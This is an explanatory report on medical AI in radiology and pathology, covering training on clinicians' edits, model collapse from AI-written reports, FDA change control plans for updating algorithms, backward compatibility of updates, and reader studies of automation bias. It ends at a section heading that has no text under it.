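*Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) treats radiologist rankings as too costly a source of preference pairs and creates the pairs automatically. Its model writes several reports, and each is scored against a reference report. The best-scoring report becomes the preferred text, and one chosen at random from the rest becomes the rejected text. Routine editing produces preference pairs at no extra cost, and they contain a radiologist's judgement instead of an automatic score.

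However, radiologists also edit for style. If one changes "the heart is enlarged" to "cardiomegaly", preference training treats the original as a mistake. Separating real corrections from changes of wording takes experts time. For *RADAR* (2026), a set of CT reports with their revisions, a language model listed the differences between the preliminary and final versions, and a radiologist checked the list. A radiologist then graded each edit by type, severity and whether it was right.

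Teaching hospitals have long produced similar pairs, because senior radiologists correct trainees' drafts. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) used 35,755 pairs from one breast imaging department. When choosing examples, the researchers left out pairs with almost no changes. This makes sense for teaching, since there is little to learn from an uncorrected report, but it also excludes any report left nearly unchanged because the senior radiologist overlooked the trainee's error.

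### The sentence nobody changed

When a radiologist leaves an AI-drafted sentence unchanged, they may have checked it against the image and agreed, found it imprecise but good enough, or not read it. The signed report is identical in all three cases.

In the median chest X-ray report at Northwestern, the edits amounted to 31% of the AI draft's word count, so at least 69% of the draft's words were left unchanged. This doesn't show that the radiologist checked them. Even a record of where the radiologist looked would not show that, because a person can look at a nodule without noticing it. Fluent writing might make errors easier to accept, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

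Suppose a patient with a cough has an X-ray that shows pneumonia in the right lung and a small nodule in the left.

| AI draft | On the X-ray | Signed report |
|---|---|---|
| "Opacity in the right lower lung, likely pneumonia." | Pneumonia | Unchanged |
| "The heart is enlarged." | Normal heart | "The heart is normal in size." |
| "No nodule or mass." | Small nodule in the left lung | Unchanged |

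The radiologist has corrected the draft's description of the heart but missed the nodule. If the developer uses the signed report as a corrected example, the next version is trained to write "No nodule or mass" for an X-ray that shows a nodule. This makes it slightly more likely to repeat the sentence for the next patient with a small nodule. If that patient's radiologist also leaves the sentence in, the following training set will contain the error twice. The correction about the heart makes the problem worse in one respect, because it suggests that someone read the whole report carefully.

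Preference training does less harm here because the nodule sentence appears in both the draft and the final version, so its effect on the comparison largely cancels out. However, the model still does not learn to find the nodule.

Training a model on its unedited sentences teaches it to repeat the mistakes physicians left in, even when few of those sentences are wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences across many reports, and 50 are wrong. Radiologists check 80% of the sentences and correct nine out of ten errors among those. They fix 36 errors and leave 14, which is only 1.5% of the 964 unedited sentences but more than a quarter of the model's errors. A developer who counted edits would also put the error rate at 3.6% instead of 5%.

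Kottler described an audit that could find such errors. Like the Royal College's, it uses software to match signed reports with the AI's findings, but a radiologist reviews a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. The missed nodule would be among the agreements, so to catch it, the reviewer has to read the X-ray afresh instead of checking whether the report sounds reasonable.

### Four generations without an editor

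*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case in which nobody corrects the drafts. The researchers trained a report-writing model on 9,781 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The model then wrote a new report for every X-ray, and the researchers trained the next version on those reports alone. They did this four times. Each version started from the same original model and used the same real X-rays, so only the text could cause a decline.

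By the fourth generation, the model's vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94, and fewer than 1% of its reports were unique. Its average sensitivity for five important findings fell from 80% to 8%. The share of reports that wrongly gave the all-clear rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. In a separate experiment with a text-only model, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports.

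Rare findings disappear from the reports first because a model tends to generate common sentences. If ten reports in 1,000 mention a fracture, and each generation of the model produces such reports half as often as they appeared in its training data, the number falls to five, then two or three, then about one, and by the fourth generation probably none. A model cannot learn to report fractures if its training reports never mention them, even if they are still visible on the X-rays.

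The results for pneumothorax are unreliable. In one passage, its detection falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the fourth-generation model diagnoses it in 95.2% of X-rays but also labels 95.2% of them normal. The automatic count may have included "no pneumothorax" as a diagnosis. The decline in the other findings does not depend on this figure.

To measure how much work such text would give doctors, He and colleagues had two physicians edit 100 hospital discharge summaries, covering 25 patients and four generations, until each was clinically acceptable. The physicians did not know which generation had produced which summary.

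| Generation | Mean edit distance | AI text retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 87.6% | Under 22% |

Edit distance is the number of characters changed as a share of the original length. It includes text the physicians added, so the two figures can total more than 100%. In this part of the study, the first generation had trained on summaries written by humans, so its 56.8% is the amount of correction the model needed before any contamination, and the rise to 87.6% is the damage from contamination.

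He and colleagues argue that human review fails in practice because busy doctors miss errors in fluent text. Their experiment does not show this, because the physicians were told to fix everything and rewrote nearly all of the worst summaries. The researchers also never trained a model on the edited versions, so the study cannot show how much ordinary editing would slow the decline.

### Which remedies worked

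He and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-2, a small, old language model, using radiology reports. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity on real reports means the model predicts radiologists' language better. Perplexity was about 5 before contamination.

| Training data in each later generation | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
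|---|---|
| AI reports only | 211.5 |
| AI reports only, up to five times as many | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
| 25% real reports, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Adding more AI reports made the model worse. Mixing in real ones helped a great deal, and the first 25% brought most of the improvement. But the model trained on this mix still wrote poor reports, using only 43 different words, compared with 62 for the model trained on AI text alone. Keeping only the AI reports that most resembled real ones and the most unusual real reports raised the number to 93, which is still far too few to describe what radiologists see on chest X-rays.

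These experiments mixed reports written entirely by humans with reports written entirely by AI. A signed report that began as an AI draft combines human and AI text, and nobody knows how much protection it offers. He and colleagues want hospitals to tag AI-generated text permanently and developers to keep a minimum share of human-written data. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes finer tags that show whether a passage came from an AI model, a measurement or a finding the radiologist had confirmed. With such tags, a developer could train only on the sentences that radiologists had changed or explicitly confirmed. Confirming every sentence would use up much of the time saved by drafting, so it makes sense to ask for confirmation only on a few dangerous findings, such as nodules and pneumothorax.

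Hospitals can also withhold drafts for a random sample of X-rays, as they can with other AI results, to keep some reports free of AI text. At Northwestern, withholding drafts for one X-ray in four would reduce the average time saved per X-ray from 29 seconds to 22.

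## The FDA's change control plans: how an algorithm may be updated after approval

The FDA authorises a device on the evidence for one particular version, and a retrained model may behave differently. The agency generally requires another submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A developer may therefore not be free to send a retrained algorithm to American hospitals, even if the feedback used to retrain it was reliable.

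A manufacturer needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or that alters what the device is for. Retraining a diagnostic model will often require one. For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to keep a record. These rules are a large part of why most diagnostic algorithms are locked, meaning they don't keep learning while in use. After its first day in use, an algorithm that learned from every new case would already differ from the version the FDA had reviewed.

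Another submission can take months. MammoSightAI is a program that moves suspicious mammograms to the front of the queue. The FDA's database shows that the agency received its application on 16 September 2025 and cleared the program 230 days later, on 4 May 2026. It also shows that MammoSightAI has no authorised change control plan, so its manufacturer would generally have to apply again before releasing a significantly different version.

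In a change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA finalized its detailed guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025.

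### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and how it should affect the device's performance. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, make it work with another company's scanners, add an input such as the patient's age, or adapt it to a group of patients within the population it already serves. A plan to "improve the algorithm as feedback comes in" would be too vague. The description also has to include how often the manufacturer expects to update the device.

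The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect and label data, retrain the model, measure its performance, and release each update. The acceptance criteria are the most important part, because the manufacturer has to commit to them before it knows the results.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change and describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias against some patients. The manufacturer must also consider the changes together, because changes that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. For example, a model retrained to reduce false alarms may flag fewer scans. If it also gives cancers lower scores on a newly added scanner, it could miss them.

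### From radiologists' corrections to a new version

An imaginary algorithm flags lung nodules on chest X-rays, but radiologists keep rejecting its marks on nipple shadows. The manufacturer's plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms when it has 5,000 new responses from radiologists, but no more than once a year. The FDA expects a plan to name any such triggers, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.

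The 5,000 responses are not yet fit for training, because the radiologists had seen the algorithm's marks before they responded. The FDA wants to know whether the labels come from the best available reference standard. The manufacturer therefore asks two other radiologists to label the X-rays without seeing the marks, and uses CT scans where patients have had them. It also adds a random sample of unflagged X-rays to look for missed nodules.

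Next, the manufacturer divides the X-rays by hospital. It uses those from 15 hospitals for training and for tuning, when developers choose between candidate models. It reserves those from five other hospitals for the final test, and the developers have no access to them until then. The FDA recommends that test data come from several sites, generally not the ones that supplied the training data.

The protocol also states which parts of the software may change during retraining, and whether new data will supplement or replace the old data. The choice of data matters for safety. In the intensive-care simulations, models deteriorated fastest when developers updated them on the latest batch alone.

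The new version is then tested against the manufacturer's promise that false alarms will fall and sensitivity will drop by no more than three percentage points. The original version found 84% of nodules, the current version finds 82%, and the new one finds 80%. The new version passes when compared with the current one, because it has lost only two points. But the FDA also recommends a comparison with the original, which the new version fails because it has lost four points. Without that second comparison, the algorithm could lose two points at every update and never fail a test.

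The manufacturer must record the failure and cannot release the new version under the plan. Baumhardt, a regulatory consultant, explains in *Small Change* (2025) that this applies only to failures the manufacturer cannot resolve. If an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may repeat the test. Reusing the same X-rays, though, makes the result less reliable, as with the sequence of versions in Moscow.

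Suppose a second candidate, trained with more examples of faint nodules, reaches 83% with fewer false alarms and passes when tested on fresh data. The manufacturer can then release it, updating the instructions and other labelling with the new performance figures, the data behind them and a description of the changes. The manufacturer also has to monitor the new version in use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the plan should cover cybersecurity checks and the conditions for going back to the previous version.

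The manufacturer releases the update without first showing the FDA the test results, which it keeps in its own records. The FDA does not intend to reassess these updates even if the manufacturer later applies for a further change. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the agency can seize. If the manufacturer follows the plan, patients' safety depends on the limits that the FDA accepted at the start.

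### A real update with a ten-point margin

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, sometimes by surgical biopsy. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

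Version 1 uses only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also receives the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two networks' outputs. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 alone. IMVARIA trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one, so doctors' feedback played no part in this update.

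Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same targets as the original device, sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Neither figure could be more than ten percentage points lower than in version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, nearly all of whom had a diagnosis supported by surgical tissue.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF, flagged | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
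| Patients without IPF, flagged | 29 of 217 | 26 of 217 |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 passed easily, but it may be no better than version 1. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The paper also reports a test that found no difference between the versions (*p* = 1.00). The number of correct answers rose from 222 to 228, so that test must have compared how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both.

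The ten-point margin is generous for a test that misses more than half of the patients with the disease. By a rough calculation, a new version that found four fewer of the 83 patients could still have passed. IMVARIA set the margin at ten points based on the uncertainty in version 1's results. A smaller original study therefore leads to a wider margin, which makes it easier for a worse version to pass.

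IMVARIA had also used these 300 patients to validate version 1. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fairer. None of the patients were in the training data, but the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on this group, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not a new, independent validation.

Manufacturers can also set targets against several earlier versions. The change control plan section of the FDA's public summary for MammoScreen 4, a mammography algorithm, refers to performance targets for versions 1, 2 and 3, according to Innolitics, which catalogues FDA clearances.

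### Changes outside the plan

A change needs a new submission if it is not in the plan, or if the manufacturer cannot make it in the way the plan prescribes. Changes made under the plan must also stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk give examples from the guidance. A company could retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, but could not use the plan to add a claim that the software predicts something new. Software that assesses skin lesions could accept photographs from more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard. Adding thermal images or offering the software directly to patients would need a new submission.

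Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. This prevents a manufacturer from relaxing a limit after a version has failed to meet it. A similar safeguard applies to rival products, many of which reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If that device has a plan, the rival must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, without any updates made under the plan.

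The guidance also covers algorithms that update themselves without human review. The FDA promises only to consider plans for such updates, based on the device's risks and the agency's experience with these updates. It suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on the automatic changes and advises them to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. A continuously learning algorithm is therefore possible under American rules, but harder to justify than one that people retrain and test once a year.

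A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify this, and each hospital's labelling should describe the version in use there. In St. Gallen, for example, the mammography algorithm worked better with a separate threshold for each make of machine. But local versions are hard to test. At St. Gallen's cancer rate, a clinic that reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have fewer than 30 cancers to test on, and one extra miss would lower measured sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

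### Few devices have a plan

Between 2023 and 2025, the FDA authorised 794 AI-enabled devices, but only 43 (5.4%) had a change control plan. These figures come from a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share may rise, because the agency authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before its guidance was final.

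The researchers call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. One likely reason is that a plan helps only a manufacturer that already knows how it will change its product. A manufacturer can foresee retraining on more X-rays, but not a request from radiologists for a new category of finding. The Moscow developer added several such categories, either in response to requests or on its own initiative. In the United States, each might have needed a new submission even if the developer had a plan that covered retraining.

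The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for planned changes. A substantial modification to a high-risk AI system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. The EU's separate medical device regulation has no direct equivalent, and mostly leaves changes to the manufacturer's quality system and the notified body, the organisation that certifies the device. A plan that satisfies the AI Act may therefore not be enough under the device rules.

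### A better algorithm can make the team worse

All the limits described so far apply to the algorithm's own accuracy. An update can stay within them and still cause problems if doctors keep trusting the algorithm in the cases where they learned the old version was reliable.

A hypothetical radiologist reads 100 chest X-rays, 60 of standing patients and 40 of patients lying in bed. The algorithm is right about all the standing patients but only half of those in bed. The radiologist has noticed this, so they accept the algorithm's answers for standing patients and make their own judgments on the bedside X-rays, getting 36 of the 40 right. An update then makes the algorithm more accurate on bedside X-rays and slightly less accurate on the others.

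| Correct answers | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Radiologist with old | Radiologist with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 standing patients | 60 | 54 | 60 | 54 |
| 40 patients in bed | 20 | 31 | 36 | 36 |
| All 100 | 80 | 85 | 96 | 90 |

The algorithm's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but the combined accuracy of the radiologist and the algorithm has fallen from 96% to 90%. The radiologist accepts six new errors per 100 X-rays and gains nothing from the algorithm's improvement on bedside X-rays, because they don't rely on it there. Even if they caught half of the new errors, combined accuracy would be only 93%. Any errors they accepted would also add wrong labels to the data for the next version.

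Backward compatibility measures how much of the old version's correct behaviour survives an update:

backward compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

If the new version still gets 16 of the 20 bedside cases that the old one got right, then together with the 54 standing patients it keeps 70 of the old version's 80 correct answers, a compatibility of 87.5%. Accuracy alone does not determine this figure. The new version makes 15 errors, and if all of them were on cases the old version got right, compatibility would be only 81% (65 of 80). An update that corrected two bedside cases and changed nothing else would raise accuracy only to 82%, but its compatibility would be 100% and the team would still get 96 cases right.

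Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced this measure in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and tried it on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They were concerned that people who work with a model form expectations about when it will be right, so an update can harm the team by making mistakes where the old model made none.

The measure is easy to calculate when the manufacturer tests both versions on the same patients. For Fibresolve, the published results imply that version 2 kept 220 of version 1's 222 correct answers, a compatibility of 99.1%. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. Close agreement is unsurprising because version 2 includes version 1's network and used it alone for 29 of the 300 patients. Building a new version around the old one may limit how much it can improve, but it also protects doctors from unexpected changes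 in the software's answers.

### Compatibility in clinical risk models

The original measure requires a threshold that turns each risk score into a yes or no. Hospitals also use these scores to decide which patients to see first, and then the order matters more than any single threshold. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) therefore uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs ordered correctly by the old model that the new model also orders correctly.

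Their small illustration has 11 patients, who form 30 such pairs. The old model orders 26 pairs correctly and the new one 28, so the AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. But the new model gets one of the original 26 wrong, so its compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

As with accuracy, a high AUC limits the damage without ruling it out. If the new model's AUC is at least as high as the old one's, rank-based compatibility cannot be lower than:

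(old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC

An update that raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 could therefore have a compatibility as low as 81%.

Ötles and colleagues then trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 1,000 patients for each original model, 5,000 for the update and 2,577 for the final test, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different divisions of the data. Ordinary training penalises a model for wrong predictions. Their method adds a second penalty for reversing pairs that the old model had ordered correctly:

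total penalty = α × prediction error + (1 − α) × incompatibility

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model ignores compatibility, and lower values give it more weight.

With both penalties weighted equally, compatibility was 96.6%, compared with 94.7% for ordinary updates. This means the new model reversed 3.4% of the previously correct pairs instead of 5.3%. This was a demanding comparison, because the researchers generated 150 ordinary updates each time and picked the best, taking compatibility into account. The AUC was 0.009 lower with the new method. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of 0.030, which would be a lot to lose for a small gain in consistency.

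The researchers did not test whether clinicians work better with the more compatible models, and they write that they do not yet know what counts as a good score. For now, a manufacturer could use the measure to compare two candidate updates, but a regulator would have little basis for setting a minimum score.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to individual patients over several model updates. The researchers used records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children. The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar in a given week. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six periods and retrained the model as new patients arrived.

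Retraining on all past data gave an average AUC of about 0.65. Retraining on only the latest period gave about 0.61, no better than leaving the model unchanged, and its accuracy varied more over time. Discarding old data was a poor strategy even though the labels came from glucose sensors and, unlike those in the intensive-care simulations, were not contaminated by the model's own errors.

Between one update and the next, up to 7% of predictions flipped from high risk to low risk or the reverse. A flip can correct an error as well as create one, so the flip rate does not measure harm. But a doctor who sees a patient's predicted risk change after an update may look for a medical cause that does not exist.

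Flips were more common in some groups than in others. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. With 496 participants, these gaps amount to only a few people, and the model was already weak. The gaps still show why a manufacturer should check stability separately for each group, since such differences did not always show up in the overall AUC.

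The same study found that models with nearly the same accuracy gave different predictions for roughly 20% to 32% of cases. If several candidate updates pass the accuracy test in a change control plan, the manufacturer could release the one that keeps the most of the old version's correct answers, with little or no loss of accuracy. It could also write a minimum compatibility with the old version into the plan, alongside the limits on sensitivity and specificity.

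Doctors also need to know where the new version has become less reliable. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users about differences in performance and retrain them where appropriate. Eglovitch reports that among the devices whose plans described how users would be notified, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, and 30% used direct correspondence. Since 45% used a single method and 30% did not use labelling, at least 15% must have relied on labelling alone. With such a device, the radiologist in the example would learn about the six new errors only by rereading the instructions, and only if the manufacturer had reported accuracy separately for standing patients.

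## Reader experiments: how often specialists catch the AI's mistakes

Specialist confirmation removes an AI error only if the specialist notices it. To measure how often that happens, researchers give doctors cases with a known diagnosis and an AI result that is sometimes wrong. Some researchers invent the wrong results, while others collect cases that a commercial product got wrong.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

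Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed an AI system had produced it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
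|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that all three groups were equally susceptible to suggestions that were too low, which can hide a cancer.

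The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the 12 may have been hard to read even without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product they use at work.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using a real product, Lunit, and mistakes it had actually made. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with Lunit six weeks later. Lunit had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

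On the 14 cancers that Lunit had missed by marking nothing in the right place, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also searched a little less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference looks too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that the readers handled the false alarms well, but they still wrongly recalled about six in ten. The software's low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which Lunit had marked three spots, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on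 that mammogram without AI, and only two did with AI.

The fall from 71% to 39% is hard to dismiss, even though nearly half of the AI results in this test were wrong, far more than in normal screening, and the readers had little practice with the software. The readers also all read without AI first, but remembering the cases from that round should have helped them in the second.

### Brain scans, bone X-rays and tissue slides

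False alarms can mislead inexperienced doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without AI, but only seven when the software wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 normal with and without the false alarms. In a study of X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI results lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

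Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a sample with under 25% tumour cells may contain too little tumour DNA for sequencing. The experts made one set of estimates alone and another with AI at least two weeks later. In 7% of the AI-aided assessments, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This percentage looks low beside those for mammography because it is a share of all the AI-aided assessments, including the many in which the AI was right.

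The experts rarely just copied the AI. They moved part of the way towards it, which psychologists call anchoring and measure as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sample has 15% tumour cells. The pathologist estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. This compromise moves the sample to the wrong side of the cutoff, so the laboratory may sequence too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. In the experiment, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Under time pressure, experts did not cross the cutoff more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

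The most useful figures on confirmation come from a small study of throat biopsies, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), by Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues. Eight pathologists each read 115 slides with and without AI, and 39 of the slides showed invasive cancer. The AI missed six of the 39, so the pathologists had 48 chances to correct a missed cancer. They corrected 29, or 60%. Of the 19 they left uncorrected, the same pathologist had recognised only five without AI, so the other 14 were probably just hard to see.

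The AI was right in the remaining 264 readings of cancer slides, but the pathologists overruled it in about 6% of them. Altogether, they missed 11.2% of cancers with the AI, compared with 17.3% without it and 15.4% for the AI alone. The AI also misclassified three precancerous growths as cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three errors.

### What happens in a working hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's flags and 97% of its negative results. They rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year.

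The fall in the rejection rate may mean that the radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking so carefully. Telling these apart would require an independent diagnosis for each scan. Mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to detect a few missed clots. Follow-up scans offer a partial check on the radiologists. When they had diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses must have been false alarms, although treatment may have dissolved other clots by then.

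Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's flags and others accepting nearly all of them. If a hospital tells patients that "a radiologist checks every result," how much that check protects them depends on the radiologist.

### Doctors using language models

With a language model, the doctor usually checks a written argument instead of a mark on an image. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw the answer and sources from a system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

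| | Right after CORA | Wrong after CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

With CORA's help, the doctors gained 110 correct answers and lost 23. They changed only 4% of their correct answers to wrong ones, a much smaller share than in the mammography experiments. But CORA was often right, so this does not show what the doctors did when it was wrong.

Trials with planted errors directly test whether physicians catch the AI's mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted it, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The course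 did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

How an AI presents correct advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several formats in radiology. A standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

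### Experience is a poor guide

Hospitals might want to reserve confirmation for their most experienced doctors, and the experiments with wrong AI advice give some support for this. Experience protected doctors against false alarms on brain scans, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

Doctors who resist bad advice may also resist good advice, and experience is a poor predictor of the balance between the two. The largest study of this question, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), covered 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who benefited, and radiologists who did worse alone did not consistently gain more. A smaller mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on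 radiologists' decisions* (2023), also found no significant difference in errors between more and less experienced readers. In a trial of 70 American physicians using GPT-4, years of practice also made no difference.

In the Nottingham experiment, readers with a median of 14 years' experience missed most of the cancers that Lunit had missed. A hospital that wants to know which of its doctors are good at confirming AI results would do better to test them on cases with known answers than to rely on seniority.

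### The error rate of a confirmed result

Three numbers determine whether confirmation makes results more accurate. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the specialist corrects, and *o* the share of its correct results that the specialist wrongly overturns. Then:

error rate after confirmation = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first term is the AI's errors that remain after the check, and the second is the new errors that the specialist adds. Confirmation lowers the total only if *o* is below *ec* ÷ (1 − *e*).

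Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the specialist corrects 60% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors and the specialist corrects 30. The specialist also reviews the 950 correct results, and if they overturn more than 30 of those, the review adds more errors than it removes. The limit for *o*, the share of correct results overturned, is therefore 30 ÷ 950, or about 3.2%.

| AI error rate | Errors corrected in 1,000 cases, at *c* = 60% | Correct results | Highest tolerable *o* |
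|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90 | 850 | 10.6% |
| 5% | 30 | 950 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 6 | 990 | 0.6% |

As an algorithm improves, specialists have fewer errors to fix and more correct results to wrongly overturn. In the throat biopsies, the pathologists corrected 60% of the cancers the AI missed but overturned about 6% of those it detected. Because the AI missed 15.4% of cancers, their review reduced the total missed. If they corrected and overturned results at the same rates with an AI that missed only 5%, they would leave 2% of cancers uncorrected and overturn another 5.7%, raising the total missed from 5% to 7.7%.

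The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did little better than that. The supposed AI was wrong 30% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of about 29% for the very experienced group and 38% for the inexperienced group. This is a harsh way to count, because choosing a neighbouring BI-RADS category is an error even if it would not change the woman's treatment.

A doctor can also override a correct AI result by keeping their own initial wrong answer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes a trial with pathologists, calls this a "missed opportunity". These cases count towards *o*. In the trial, AI assistance still more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis, but that result compares pathologists with and without AI. To judge confirmation, researchers must also compare pathologists using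 AI with the AI alone.

### AI alone, doctors alone and the two together

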